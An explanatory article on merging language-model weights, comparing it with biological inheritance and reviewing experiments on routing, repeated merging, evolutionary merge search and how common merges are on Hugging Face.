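Gilestro compared routing with averaging on three specialists, trained on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On deliberately hard tasks with a 7-billion-parameter base, the averaged model scored 0.41 overall, the same as the best single specialist. Routing scored 0.50 and was ahead in all three training runs. The gap was larger with a 1.7-billion-parameter base from another developer, where routing scored 0.33 and the averaged model scored 0.17, doing worse than the best specialist every time.

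On easy tasks, the 7-billion-parameter averaged model already scored perfectly on two of the three kinds, so routing couldn't improve on it much. The base model could do most of those tasks by itself, so dilution could do little damage. Gilestro concludes that routing's advantage depends on how far the averaged model falls short of what the specialists could score together, and that neither model size nor task difficulty alone predicts this.

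These scores depend on every question reaching the right specialist. Routing is easy when the tasks are as distinct as arithmetic and string puzzles, but a user's question may need two skills at once or fit none of the specialists. Routing also requires storing every specialist, although this takes little space if they are stored as adapters.

### The Fisher–Muller effect

Merging can also combine strengths from different parents. Biologists call this advantage of sexual reproduction the *Fisher–Muller effect*, after Ronald Fisher and the geneticist Hermann Muller. Suppose two useful mutations arise in different individuals. If they reproduce by copying themselves, their lines compete and one mutation is usually lost, unless it arises again in the surviving line. If they mate, a child can inherit both mutations.

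The effect depends on particulate inheritance. Suppose two parents carry different mutations, each adding 8 to fitness, and each parent passes its mutation on half of the time. A quarter of the children then inherit both mutations and gain 16, half gain 8, and a quarter gain nothing. Under blending, every child would get half of each advantage, 4 + 4 = 8, and be no fitter than its parents. The average gain is 8 in both cases, but only particulate inheritance produces children with 16 for selection to favor.

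Gilestro reports the same kind of gain in merged models. On the easier tasks, merges of three specialists scored higher overall than the best parent at each of three base sizes: 0.65 against 0.59 with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.66 against 0.61 with 1.7 billion, and 0.87 against 0.81 with 7 billion. The merges were also more even across kinds of task. With the 1.7-billion-parameter base, the merge scored 0.32 on its worst kind of task, while the best specialist scored 0.13 on its worst.

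These results rule out exact blending. If every skill blended exactly, the merge's overall score would be the mean of its parents' overall scores, and the merge couldn't beat the best parent. But the results don't show that the merge inherited the skills whole, because a merge that keeps most of each skill can also beat parents that have only one. The gain also didn't depend on selecting among weights. With the smallest base, TIES and plain averaging did about equally well, although only TIES beat the best parent by a statistically clear margin.

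A single merge also lacks the variety that makes the biological effect powerful. Gilestro created this variety by merging the same specialists in many random proportions and keeping the merge that scored best on held-out questions. In every training run, this beat a merge with preset proportions on hard tasks, including one run in which the preset merge failed badly. Akiba and colleagues' search works in much the same way. In both cases the proportions vary between candidates, so selection can favor some over others even if every candidate is a blend.

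### Why a weight is not a gene

TIES and RAM can pass on a weight change whole, but the behavior it supported may be lost, because a weight's effect depends on the other weights. In the two-weight network described earlier, one parent has weights 1 and 3 and the other has 3 and 1. Both output 3, and their average outputs 4. A child that takes its first weight from one parent and its second from the other has weights 1 and 1 or 3 and 3, so it outputs 1 or 9, both further from the parents' output than the average's 4.

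Genes also depend on each other, which biologists call *epistasis*. In Gilestro's simulations, strong epistasis made the offspring of two well-adapted parents worse than either parent, because mating broke up combinations of genes that had worked. But mating reshuffles genes every generation, so natural selection acts on them in many combinations. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward a weight for working with another model's weights.

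Traits are also hard to locate in a network. DARE can delete a random 90% of the changes fine-tuning made to a specialist's weights and leave its skill almost intact, once the remaining changes are rescaled. If nearly any tenth of the changes is enough, the skill isn't stored in particular weights. Many biological traits depend on thousands of genes too, but deleting a gene removes whatever it contributed.

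The private changes in Yuan and colleagues' agents are the best candidates for something like a gene, since they improved one field and did not affect the others. But even the programming agent, which had the fewest changes, had around 14 million private ones, and most of its changes were at weights that other agents had also altered. Whether a change is private also depends on which other agents are compared, so private changes are not fixed units that a model carries from one merge to the next.

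Selecting weights can weaken a trait more than averaging does. In Zhou and Rodolà's merges, TIES removed more of the broad misalignment than a plain average did. If a trait depends on many weight changes working together, discarding some of them may weaken it more than shrinking them all.

Gilestro proposes that the unit of inheritance is the convention rather than the weight. But when he merged parents that sorted in opposite orders, the merged model usually followed neither order correctly, so averaging doesn't pass on conventions whole.

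### Recovering a parent

A parent's trait can reappear after a merge, as shortness did in Mendel's peas, only if the information that distinguishes the parents survives somewhere.

A plain average doesn't contain it. But anyone who has kept one parent can recover the other exactly, apart from rounding, by doubling the merged weights and subtracting that parent. TIES doesn't allow this, because B's change at weight 3 left no trace in the result.

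Other methods deliberately store extra information. *Towards Reversible Model Merging For Low-rank Weights* (2025) describes EMR-Merging, which builds one shared model and adds a *mask* and a scaling factor for each parent. The mask uses one bit per weight to record whether to apply the shared change when the model does that parent's task. A mask takes a sixteenth of the space of a full copy in the usual 16-bit format.

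The TIES result in the table has changes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. Such a mask recovers parent A exactly if it keeps all three, and C if it keeps only the second. No mask fully recovers B, because the best one also keeps only the second change and so misses B's change of −0.3 at weight 3.

RAM preserves private changes in full. Subtracting the base from the merged model reveals them, but identifying which parent each one came from requires a mask. Routing avoids this problem because it keeps the adapters in separate files. Anyone who may later want to remove a skill, or pass it on undiluted, therefore has to keep the adapter that holds it.

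## What happens over many generations of merging?

A merged model can be fine-tuned and merged again, and so can its offspring. Under blending inheritance, each round of merging removes some of the variety among the models, and each round of fine-tuning adds some. The balance between the two determines whether the population runs out of variety. The models can also lose quality, which is a separate problem, as they did in one six-generation experiment.

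### How much variety remains

By the formula from the first section, N equal parents have offspring with a variance of V(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, where V is the parents' variance and r is the correlation between parents that merge with each other. Let M be the variance that new differences add in each generation, through mutation in living things or fine-tuning in models. The next generation's variance is then

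V′ = V(1 + (N − 1)r)/N + M.

The variance stops changing when V′ equals V, which happens at

V = MN/((N − 1)(1 − r)).

With two unrelated parents, the variance stays at 2M from one generation to the next, because merging halves it to M and the new differences add M back. The table shows several populations that all start with a variance of 16.

| Parents per merge | r | M | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Limit |
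|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 8.3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The starting variance has no effect on the limit. With ten parents per merge, nearly all the variance at any moment comes from the latest round of fine-tuning.

*Model 8*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, checks a version of this arithmetic that goes back to a 1985 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Each of 1,000 simulated people copies five random members of the previous generation and adopts the average of their values. With perfect copying, everyone has the same value after 100 generations. When each copy includes a random error with a variance of 0.5, the variance of the population's values settles at about 0.124, close to the predicted 0.125.

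The formula above gives 0.625 for the same case. The two figures are consistent because the simulation's figure is the variance just after averaging, and the formula's is the variance just after new differences arise. A population of models will likewise look much more varied after fine-tuning than after merging, so researchers studying variety have to state when they measured it.

The recursion is exact for weights if each merge averages its parents equally and the new changes are unrelated to the existing differences. It may not hold for behavior, but it shows that blending can't eliminate the variety in a population that keeps producing plenty of it.

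### Two replies to Jenkin

In 1930, Fisher used the same arithmetic to argue against blending inheritance. He pointed out that mutation would have to replace half the variance in every generation to keep it steady, so almost every individual would have to be a mutant in many characters at once. Natural selection would also have to act on a useful variation almost as soon as it appeared, before blending diluted it.

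Nothing like this happens in living things. In fruit flies, any particular mutation seldom occurs in more than one individual in 100,000. Fisher also cited experiments on self-fertilizing beans, from which breeders can establish lines with almost no heritable variation. Selecting the largest or smallest beans in such a line for ten or twenty generations left their average size unchanged. If bean size blended, mutation would have restored nearly all the usual variation in that time, and selection could have changed the average.

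Fine-tuning, however, mutates many weights at once in nearly every model. A mutation rate that was absurd for beans is routine for models, so Fisher's objection to blending as a theory of heredity doesn't apply to merging. He also argued that mutations this common can set the direction of evolution, whereas selection sets it when mutations are rare. If that also holds for merging, what developers fine-tune their models to do could shape a merging population as much as their choice of which models to keep.

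Jenkin's argument that blending would swamp a rare advantage also contains an error. The blog post *Jenkin Off* (The Big Questions, 2009) points out that under his model, all life on Earth would end after a few generations. His figures give an ordinary couple only one surviving child, but because every child has two parents, a couple must leave two to keep the population steady.

Correcting this changes the result. In a steady population, the number of a sport's descendants doubles each generation even without any advantage, which cancels the halving of the advantage in each descendant. The better survival that Jenkin gave the sport and its descendants then multiplies the total advantage by 2, by 1.5, by 1.25 and so on, or about 4.8 times in all. On average, a single sport therefore permanently adds about 4.8 times its own advantage to the population, although the gain is spread too thinly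 for anyone to see.

One sport in a million individuals still has very little effect, but if similar sports keep appearing, the gains accumulate. According to Gilestro, the geneticist Michael Bulmer concluded in a 2004 reassessment that Jenkin's arithmetic fails even under blending if the mutation recurs. The mutation rate has to be high enough to replace the variation that blending removes, the same condition Fisher found so implausible in nature.

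### Rare abilities and many parents

Developers can also combine models by training a new one on text from several parents. Gilestro proved a result about this kind of inheritance by treating a model's knowledge as a list of *items*, such as facts or skills, each with a probability of appearing in one sample of the model's output. Suppose each of N parents has independently kept a rare item with probability q, and the item appears in one sample from a parent that has it with probability p. A child learns from n samples, drawn either from one parent chosen at random or from an equal mixture of all N.

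If np is far below 1, the item is equally likely to reach the child either way. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. With one random parent, the chance that the parent has the item is q. If it does, the chance that the item appears among n samples is about np. Together these give qnp.
2. With a mixture in which j parents have the item, its probability in each sample is jp/N, so the chance that it appears is about njp/N.
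3. On average j is Nq, so the chance for the mixture is also qnp.

Adding parents makes it more likely that at least one of them has a given item, but dilutes the item in the same proportion. For example, if each of ten parents has a 10% chance of having an item, and the item makes up 0.1% of the output of any parent that has it, then with 100 samples the child gets the item 0.95% of the time from one random parent and 0.99% of the time from the mixture of all ten.

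The result doesn't hold for common items. If an item makes up 5% of the output of a parent that has it, the child gets it 10% of the time from one parent and 33% of the time from the mixture. A parent with a common item supplies more copies than it takes for the child to get it, so spreading them out does little harm.

There is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten parents has the item, but averaging doesn't take advantage of this. A method that took each item from whichever parent held it most strongly would benefit from every parent added. Gilestro calls this a *union* and notes that it requires some way of checking which parent is right. The benefit shrinks as the parents become more alike: if the correlation between their holdings is 0.5, the chance that at least one has the item falls to 38%.

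All of this concerns averaged outputs. Averaging weights can preserve or destroy a rare ability in ways the proposition doesn't cover, and Gilestro applies it to weight averaging only as an analogy.

New variation can also come from outside the population. In Gilestro's simulation of models that learn from their predecessors' output, each generation also learned from m samples of real data. Variety, measured as the chance that two samples differ, settled at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the variety in the real data when m was a small part of the training set. So ten real samples per generation preserve about 95% of it, whether the model learns from thousands of other samples or millions. Keeping a rare item takes far more real samples. If it appears on average once in 10,000 real samples, 10,000 new ones per generation have only a 63% chance of including it.

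### When models become relatives

Repeated merging of language models can stall in the way the recursion suggests. *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares this with inbreeding. It defines *model kinship* as the similarity between two models' task vectors, usually measured as a correlation, so identical changes from the base give 1 and unrelated changes give about 0. For more than two models, kinship is the average over all pairs.

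Their measure of success, the *merge gain*, is the merged model's average score minus the mean of its parents' scores (the mid-parent value). Exact blending would therefore always give a gain of zero.

Among public merges of models based on Mistral-7B, a language model from the French company Mistral, higher kinship went with smaller gains. Kinship had a correlation of −0.50 with the gain and −0.59 with the size of the change, whether gain or loss. Kinship is therefore a better guide to how far a merge will depart from the mid-parent value than to whether it will turn out better or worse. Some relationship of this kind is inevitable, because merging two identical models changes nothing. The evidence is thin, since the reported significance levels imply a sample of only about 15 merges.

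Hu and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B: MetaMath, a mathematics specialist, and two general assistants, Open-chat and Mistral's Instruct. In each generation they merged the best models so far in pairs and added the merged models to the pool. They scored every model on three tests, covering pronouns, school mathematics and resistance to common misconceptions.

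The best original model averaged 66.28. The best merge reached 66.84 in the first generation and 68.72 in the second, but did not improve in the next two. By then the models being merged had a kinship of up to 0.98, compared with 0.05 or less among the originals.

Inbreeding explains only part of this. The 68.72 model had the largest gain in the experiment, 2.16 points, yet its parents had a kinship of 0.93. The scores and gains imply that these parents were Open-chat and a first-generation merge of Open-chat with MetaMath. The result was roughly three quarters Open-chat and one quarter MetaMath, so a single merge with unequal shares could have produced much the same model. Two other second-generation merges had less closely related parents (kinship 0.57 and 0.58) and scored about 4 points below the mid-parent value.

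Hu and colleagues tried to escape the plateau by adding a step that merges the best model with the one least related to it. This reached 69.06 in the third generation and 69.13 in the fifth. The final score is only 0.41 points above the simpler strategy's, and the search with the extra step ran longer and tried more models. Merging at random reached 68.55, so the choice of partners mattered little here.

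The order of merging mattered more. When the team merged the three original models one after another, the final scores were 58.84, 61.35 and 68.11, depending on the order. If each merge is an equal average, the last model to join contributes half of the result and the other two contribute a quarter each.

Kinship may be more useful for deciding when to stop merging. Hu and colleagues estimate that stopping once the best models have a kinship above 0.9 would save about 30% of the time with negligible loss. But their best second-generation merge came from parents above that threshold, so a developer who applied the rule strictly would have missed it.

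### Six generations of language models

Those experiments only merged existing models. Gilestro let models learn something new between merges, as they would in a real line of development. He started three lineages from the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and taught them six skills, one per generation, in a different order for each lineage. The skills came from public tests of science knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension and similar abilities.

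In each generation, the child started with its parent's adapter and trained on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of skills its lineage had already learned. Training on old examples, known as *replay*, is a standard protection against forgetting. A lineage could then merge with a partner in whichever of three proportions (50:50, 30:70 or 70:30) did best on held-out questions. The table shows the best lineage's final average accuracy on all six skills.

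| Policy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge every time through generation 2, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.792 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge with another lineage every generation, with replay examples written by the models | 0.31 |
| Merge with another lineage every generation | 0.27 |

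The lineages that had to merge every time kept up with the unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. They failed to learn the later skills, and their accuracy on the skills they had already been taught fell to 0.24, while the lineages that never merged, or could skip a merge, stayed near 0.78.

Blending doesn't predict this collapse in ability. If behavior blended exactly, the merging lineages would become more alike, as the arithmetic at the start of this section shows, but merging would not change their average accuracy. The cause must lie in how well the averaged weights work together.

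Merging did help at first. Lineages that could refuse a merge led the unmerged ones by 0.68 to 0.60, because they merged with partners that had skills they lacked. The lead disappeared once every lineage had learned every skill. One model that learned all six skills in turn reached 0.80, so merging brought the lineages to that level sooner but did not raise it.

### What caused the collapse?

As the generations passed in the original schedule, partners had fewer new skills to contribute, the adapters had trained for longer, and each lineage had learned more skills, including two with conflicting answer formats. Because these changes happened together, Gilestro ran further experiments to separate their effects.

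Poor replay data was not the cause. The collapse occurred both with verified real examples and with examples that the models had generated.

He also tested whether merging stops helping when partners have nothing new to offer. He changed the schedule so that the lineages had identical skills at the start, differed most in the third generation and were identical again at the end. The share of merges that the lineages refused still rose steadily, from 44% to 89%. Across both schedules, refusals had a correlation of 0.31 with the generation. Their correlation with what the partner had to offer was only −0.07 after he accounted for the generation. A fixed rule to stop after generation 2 did just as well as testing every merge, so refusing merges helped by stopping the merging in time, not by selecting good partners.

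Conflicting answer formats did not determine when the collapse began. Gilestro taught two skills with conflicting answer formats in the first two generations of one population and the last two generations of another. Lineages that merged every time collapsed in both populations, finishing at 0.28 and 0.39, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for lineages that never merged. In the population that learned the conflicting skills last, the decline began in generation 4, before either skill was taught.

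Gilestro concludes that conflicting conventions determine how much damage each merge does, and that something else, which grows with the generations, determines when training can no longer repair it. But the early start of the decline is hard to reconcile with his broader claim that only contradictions break merges, because he counts the skills learned by then as compatible. The remaining possible causes are the age of the adapters and the number of skills in each, which rose together in all his schedules. Age is plausible, since other researchers have found that training the parents longer can make a plain average worse.

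Selection between lineages made little difference. When he replaced the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation, never merging still finished slightly ahead, at 0.804 compared with 0.793 for merging only when it helped.

Merging with an ancestor did better than merging with another lineage in every training run. Gilestro likens the ancestor to a *seed bank*, the store of dormant seeds in the soil that lets plants breed with earlier generations. He thinks the ancestor works better because it shares every convention its descendant learned from it. A simpler explanation may be enough. An ancestor's weights lie on the training path that led to its descendant, so averaging the two partly undoes the last three generations of training rather than combining separately trained adapters. Hess and colleagues similarly found that traits survived merging better when one parent descended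 from the other.

The experiment covers three lineages, one small base model and three training runs, and few models were available for each lineage to merge with. The difference between 0.27 and 0.80 is too large to be chance, but another base model or a larger population might collapse later or not at all.

### Evolution that protects variety

Other researchers have merged models for many more rounds without a collapse. They discard bad offspring, which the lineages that had to merge could not do.

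Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, designed a search of this kind at Sakana AI, the company behind the earlier work on evolving merges. Their method, M2N2, maintains an archive of 15 or 20 models and repeats these steps:

1. Choose one parent, favoring models that score well.
2. Choose a second parent that succeeds where the first one fails. The researchers call this *attraction*.
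3. Pick a random point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio. If the first parent has a share of 0.7 before that point, it has 0.3 after it.
4. Add the child to the archive if it beats the worst model there, which then drops out.

Making the models compete for credit is meant to protect variety. Each training question is worth a fixed amount, which the models share in proportion to their scores on it. If ten models answer a question correctly, each gets a tenth of the credit; if only one does, it gets all of it. A mediocre model with one rare skill can therefore survive among better models that all have the same skills.

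Abrantes and colleagues first evolved small networks from random weights to recognize handwritten digits, using both merging and random changes. In an ordinary genetic algorithm, which rewards only total score, merging sped up progress at first but then led the population to settle on a worse solution than the same algorithm found without merging. M2N2 kept improving and reached a considerably higher accuracy.

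Variety alone did not ensure a good population. MAP-Elites, an established method that reserves places for different kinds of model, kept its population more varied than M2N2 did but filled many of those places with poor models. Between them, its models also recognized fewer digits than M2N2's did.

The team then merged two 7-billion-parameter language models, one specialized in mathematics and the other in tasks such as online shopping. They added no random changes this time, because such changes work poorly in large models. M was therefore 0 in the recursion, so every model in the archive was a mixture of the two originals. The ordinary genetic algorithm ended with an archive of nearly identical models. The table gives average test scores from three runs of each method.

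| Model or method | School mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Mid-parent value | 40.3 | 44.4 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

Competition for credit seems to account for most of M2N2's lead over the ordinary algorithm, since removing attraction lowered the score by only half a point. The best merges kept 98% of the shopping specialist's score but lost almost half of the mathematics specialist's. Sending each question to the right specialist would average 81.6, so evaluating 1,000 candidates did not produce a merge that came close to inheriting both skills in full.

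Abrantes and colleagues suggest that models evolving together will stay compatible, because a model that no longer merges well leaves no successful offspring. They have not tested this. If they are right, it would help explain why the lineages in the six-generation experiment did so badly, since nothing removed the lineages that merged poorly.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, rely more on new variation. They started with ten adapters for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, each trained in a different field. Their method, GENOME, ran for ten rounds and scored models on 200 examples of the target task. In each round it merged some pairs, giving the better-scoring parent a larger share, and added small random numbers to a fifth of the weights in some models. It then kept the best models and filled the remaining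 places at random, with better odds for higher scorers.

Repeated merging with selection did much better than merging all ten adapters at once. On school mathematics, the evolved model scored 49.3%, the best original adapter 40.8%, and a single weighted average of all ten 39.5%. On a reading test that requires calculation, they scored 35.3%, 30.4% and 22.6% respectively.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the parts of an extended version one at a time and measured the effect on three tests. In this version, models also learn from the population's best and worst members, and the answers of the top three models are combined at the end. Replacing selection with random choice lowered scores by an average of 14.7%. Removing the random changes lowered them by 4.7%, and removing the merging lowered them by 3.7%, the smallest drop for any part. Even the version without the merging step contained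 some merging, because the population began as random mixtures of the ten adapters. Most of the progress came from choosing among models, and merging was one of several ways to produce them.

### Parents that remain available

A plant that has set seed eventually dies, but a model that has become a parent is still a file. The recursion for variance assumes that each generation replaces the one before, which need not be true of models. Suppose every merge averages a model from the current generation with one of the originals, chosen at random. If V₀ is the variance among the originals, the variance among the new models is

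V′ = (V + V₀)/4 + M.

Even with no new variation, the variance settles at V₀/3 instead of falling to zero. The original models still have the full variance V₀ among them, so a developer who wants the lost variation back can start again from them.

Developers can lose this protection if they delete old adapters or move to a new base model that the old ones can't merge with. An even merge with an ancestor also halves every weight change the lineage has made since, and in the six-generation experiment, the lineages that did this finished 14 points below those that never merged. An old model is more useful for recovering something the population has lost than for regular merging.

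## How much merging is there in real AI lineages?

Merged models make up about 2% of public models with recorded ancestry. Laboratories also average models, but these are often snapshots of one training run or near-identical relatives. Several leading companies publish too little for outsiders to tell whether they merge models. So how far the findings about merging apply to a model in use depends on what its developers averaged.

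### Checkpoints, siblings and strangers

*Checkpoint averaging* combines snapshots, called checkpoints, from a single training run, so it averages versions of the same model. *Sibling merging* combines models that one laboratory trained separately from a shared base, either on the same task, as in a model soup, or on different tasks. Other merges combine models released by different developers. Only the last two kinds involve several distinct parents.

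Checkpoint averaging is older than the term "model merging". Crisostomi points out that the exponential moving average, a long-established training technique, is an example of it. After each step, the developer updates a running average θ̄ with the newest weights θ:

θ̄_new = βθ̄_old + (1 − β)θ.

In an exponential moving average with decay rate β, a checkpoint from k steps ago has a share of (1 − β)βᵏ. If β is 0.9, the latest checkpoint contributes 10%, the one before it 9% and the one before that 8.1%. The shares of old checkpoints shrink toward zero, but the average keeps most of what they learned because later checkpoints retain it.

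*Extra-Merge* (2026) reports that LAWA, a 2022 method that averages recent checkpoints, can greatly reduce the training needed to reach a given level of performance. Later work found larger gains at high learning rates, where training explores more widely. Tests on Baichuan 2, a Chinese language model, confirmed that averaging helps at different stages of pretraining.

Developers who try merging don't always keep the result. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes 22 merges of checkpoints from the end of one training run. The developers hoped merging would cancel out some of the noise in the weights, but it brought a trade-off instead of a clear gain, so they kept an unmerged checkpoint as their main base model.

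Checkpoint averaging says little about blending inheritance, since checkpoints from late in a run have nearly the same traits.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. If the uploader named a model's parent, the record links the model to that parent, and joining these links produces family trees.

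To measure how much relatives resemble each other, they treated each model's metadata as its DNA. This is a short text that lists the model's license, languages, task and software, among other things. They compared two models in three steps:

1. Count how often each term appears in each model's metadata.
2. Divide each count by the fraction of all models whose metadata contain the term, so that rare terms count for more.
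3. Treat the two lists of numbers as vectors, v₁ and v₂, and compute their cosine similarity, v₁ · v₂/(‖v₁‖‖v₂‖).

Relatives were more alike than random pairs, as expected. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If children differed from their parent only by random changes, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent.

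A change shared by all the children can explain why siblings are closer to each other than to their parent. Suppose each child differs from the parent by a shared change d and a private change e, with the private changes unrelated and of equal size. The squared distance from parent to child is then ‖d‖² + ‖e‖², while the squared distance between siblings is 2‖e‖². Siblings are closer whenever the shared change is larger than the private one.

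Laufer and colleagues found several changes that sibling models share. Children list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly only English. Their documentation is about half as long as their parents', and around 30% of derived models have documentation labeled as automatically generated. Some of the resemblance between siblings may therefore come from the software people use to fine-tune and upload models.

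These results don't show whether models inherit behavior, because the comparison used neither the models' weights nor their answers. A child model may be listed as English-only and still handle French as well as its parent.

Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. They left merges out of the similarity analysis because a model in a family tree can have only one parent. They liken fine-tuning to asexual reproduction and merging to sexual reproduction, and leave the study of merges to later work. They suggest that if merging became popular, it could join almost all the separate families into one network.

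### What share of public models are merges?

Estimates range from about 1% to 30%, mostly because they count different things.

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang et al., 2026) mapped every usable parent–child link on Hugging Face as of February 3, 2026. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) studied 317,133 language models and counted the sequences of steps that produced them, such as fine-tuning followed by merging. More than half of the models had no label for how they were made, so Ajibode and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the missing labels from configuration files and tags.

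Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, weighted models by downloads. Trained annotators labeled 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Crisostomi's figure covers only models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking of open language models.

| What was counted | Source | Share that were merges |
|---|---|---|
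| Models in the network of recorded relationships | Wei and colleagues | 2.1% |
| Sequences of steps, using only uploaders' labels | Ajibode and colleagues | 16.8% |
| The same, with missing labels predicted | Ajibode and colleagues | 4.4% |
| Downloads of popular models in 2025 | Longpre and colleagues | 1.3% |
| Models on the Open LLM Leaderboard | Crisostomi | about 30% |

The best available figure for the share of public models that are merges is 2.1%, or 14,455 in a network of 685,139. That count includes some models that weren't made by averaging, because the "merge" label also covers models assembled from different parts. For example, the network lists Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge of an image model and a language model, whose weights don't correspond and so can't be averaged.

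Missing labels can make these counts misleading. When Ajibode and colleagues used a classifier to fill them in, the number of models in merge-only sequences rose only from 6,150 to 6,443, while the number in fine-tuning-only sequences rose from 13,668 to 79,062. People apparently tend to label merges but often leave fine-tuned models unlabeled. But the classifier is wrong about 17% of the time, and it may mistake some merges for fine-tuned models, since averaging doesn't change a model's architecture.

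The leaderboard figure is high partly because merging takes little compute, so people without the hardware to train a model can still produce a merge and submit it. A large share of leaderboard entries doesn't imply a large share of use. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues studied, merges fell from 3.8% of downloads in 2023 to 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. However, their annotators could not have recognized merges that developers didn't disclose.

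Merging is also concentrated in language models. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that it was about 35 times as common in language models as in vision models. An overall share of 2% therefore understates merging in language models and overstates it elsewhere.

All these maps depend on incomplete records. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. The maps also differ in what counts as a link. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a dataset from July 2025 with about 3 million links between models, while Wei and colleagues' network from seven months later has 682,785.

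Comparing models' weights could fill some of the gaps. *modelDNA* (2026) presents a method that uses a sample of each model's weights as a fingerprint to identify its parents and break merges down into their components. This is possible because averaging leaves a regular pattern in the weights. If two candidate parents have 0.2 and 0.6 at some position and the merged model has 0.5, the second parent's share must be 75%, and an average that used the same proportions throughout would show that share at thousands of other positions. Under blending inheritance, a child's height can't reveal its parents' heights, but a model has billions of weights to compare, and its parents may still be available for download.

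### What laboratories disclose

Some laboratories report merging sibling models. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes averaging models trained with different data or settings at each stage of post-training. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI repeated a late stage of pretraining with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting models. In both cases, as in a model soup, the siblings had learned much the same things, so they had few unique traits for averaging to dilute.

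Google's report on Gemma 3 (2025) lists improved versions of two averaging methods, WARP and WARM. WARP averages language models trained by reinforcement learning. WARM averages *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during that training, so the averaged weights affect the final model only through the scores.

Two other reports from 2025 describe merges of specialists, which are closer to the experiments in earlier sections. For Command A, Cohere trained separate experts in fields such as programming, mathematics and safety, merged them, and then trained the result further, so the merge alone doesn't account for the released model's behavior. For UI-TARS-2, a model that operates computers, ByteDance trained separate agents for different kinds of task from the same starting point and combined them by interpolating their weights.

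These examples show that sibling merging is used in some production models, but not how common it is. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models or a full account of how they train them. Google has described how it makes Gemma, but it may make Gemini, its closed family of models, differently. Outsiders can't check closed models for signs of merging without the weights, and a developer's failure to mention merging in a public document isn't evidence that it doesn't merge.

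Publishing a model's weights doesn't always settle its ancestry. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring the spread of the weights in certain parts of each layer. According to *modelDNA*, the two models' patterns had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

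### One parent or several

Fine-tuning a single parent is far more common than merging. Wei and colleagues' network contains 243,502 fine-tuned models and 270,177 adapters, or more than 35 for every merge. A fine-tuned child starts with all of its parent's weights, undiluted. It can lose a trait only if further training changes the weights behind it.

Merging at this rate would do little to make models more alike. Suppose a fraction m of each generation comes from merging two unrelated parents equally, while the rest have one parent each. If parents are chosen at random from a large population, the recursion for variance from the previous section becomes

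V′ = (1 − m/2)V + M,

where V is the present variance and M is what new fine-tuning adds. If every model is a merge, m is 1 and the variance settles at 2M, as before. If m is 0.04, about the share that Ajibode and colleagues estimate for language models, only 2% of the variance disappears each generation and it settles at 50M. (Real developers don't choose parents at random. Most build on a few popular models, which reduces variety even without merging.)

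Most recorded lines are also too short for repeated merging to matter. Laufer and colleagues' counts imply that only 21% of fine-tuned models with a recorded parent also have a recorded grandparent, and only 6% have a great-grandparent. Some lines, however, reach nearly 40 generations. Ajibode and colleagues also found a few lineages in which developers merged, fine-tuned and merged again, for four rounds of merging in all. These are the closest public counterparts to the laboratory experiments on repeated merging.

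Evidence is mixed on whether merged models make influential parents. For each model, Wei and colleagues counted the new models that appeared in the next 90 days and built on it alone (X), on both it and its parents (Y), or on its parents alone (Z). They then calculated

(X − Z)/(X + Y + Z),

which is 1 if everyone switches to the new model and −1 if everyone stays with its parents. The average was −0.53 among models that had both parents and descendants, and merged models tended to score lower than fine-tuned ones. Horwitz and colleagues, however, found that the descendants of merged language models had 30% more downloads on average than those of their unmerged siblings. The results are compatible, because Wei and colleagues counted descendants of all kinds of model, while Horwitz and colleagues measured how often people downloaded the descendants of language models.

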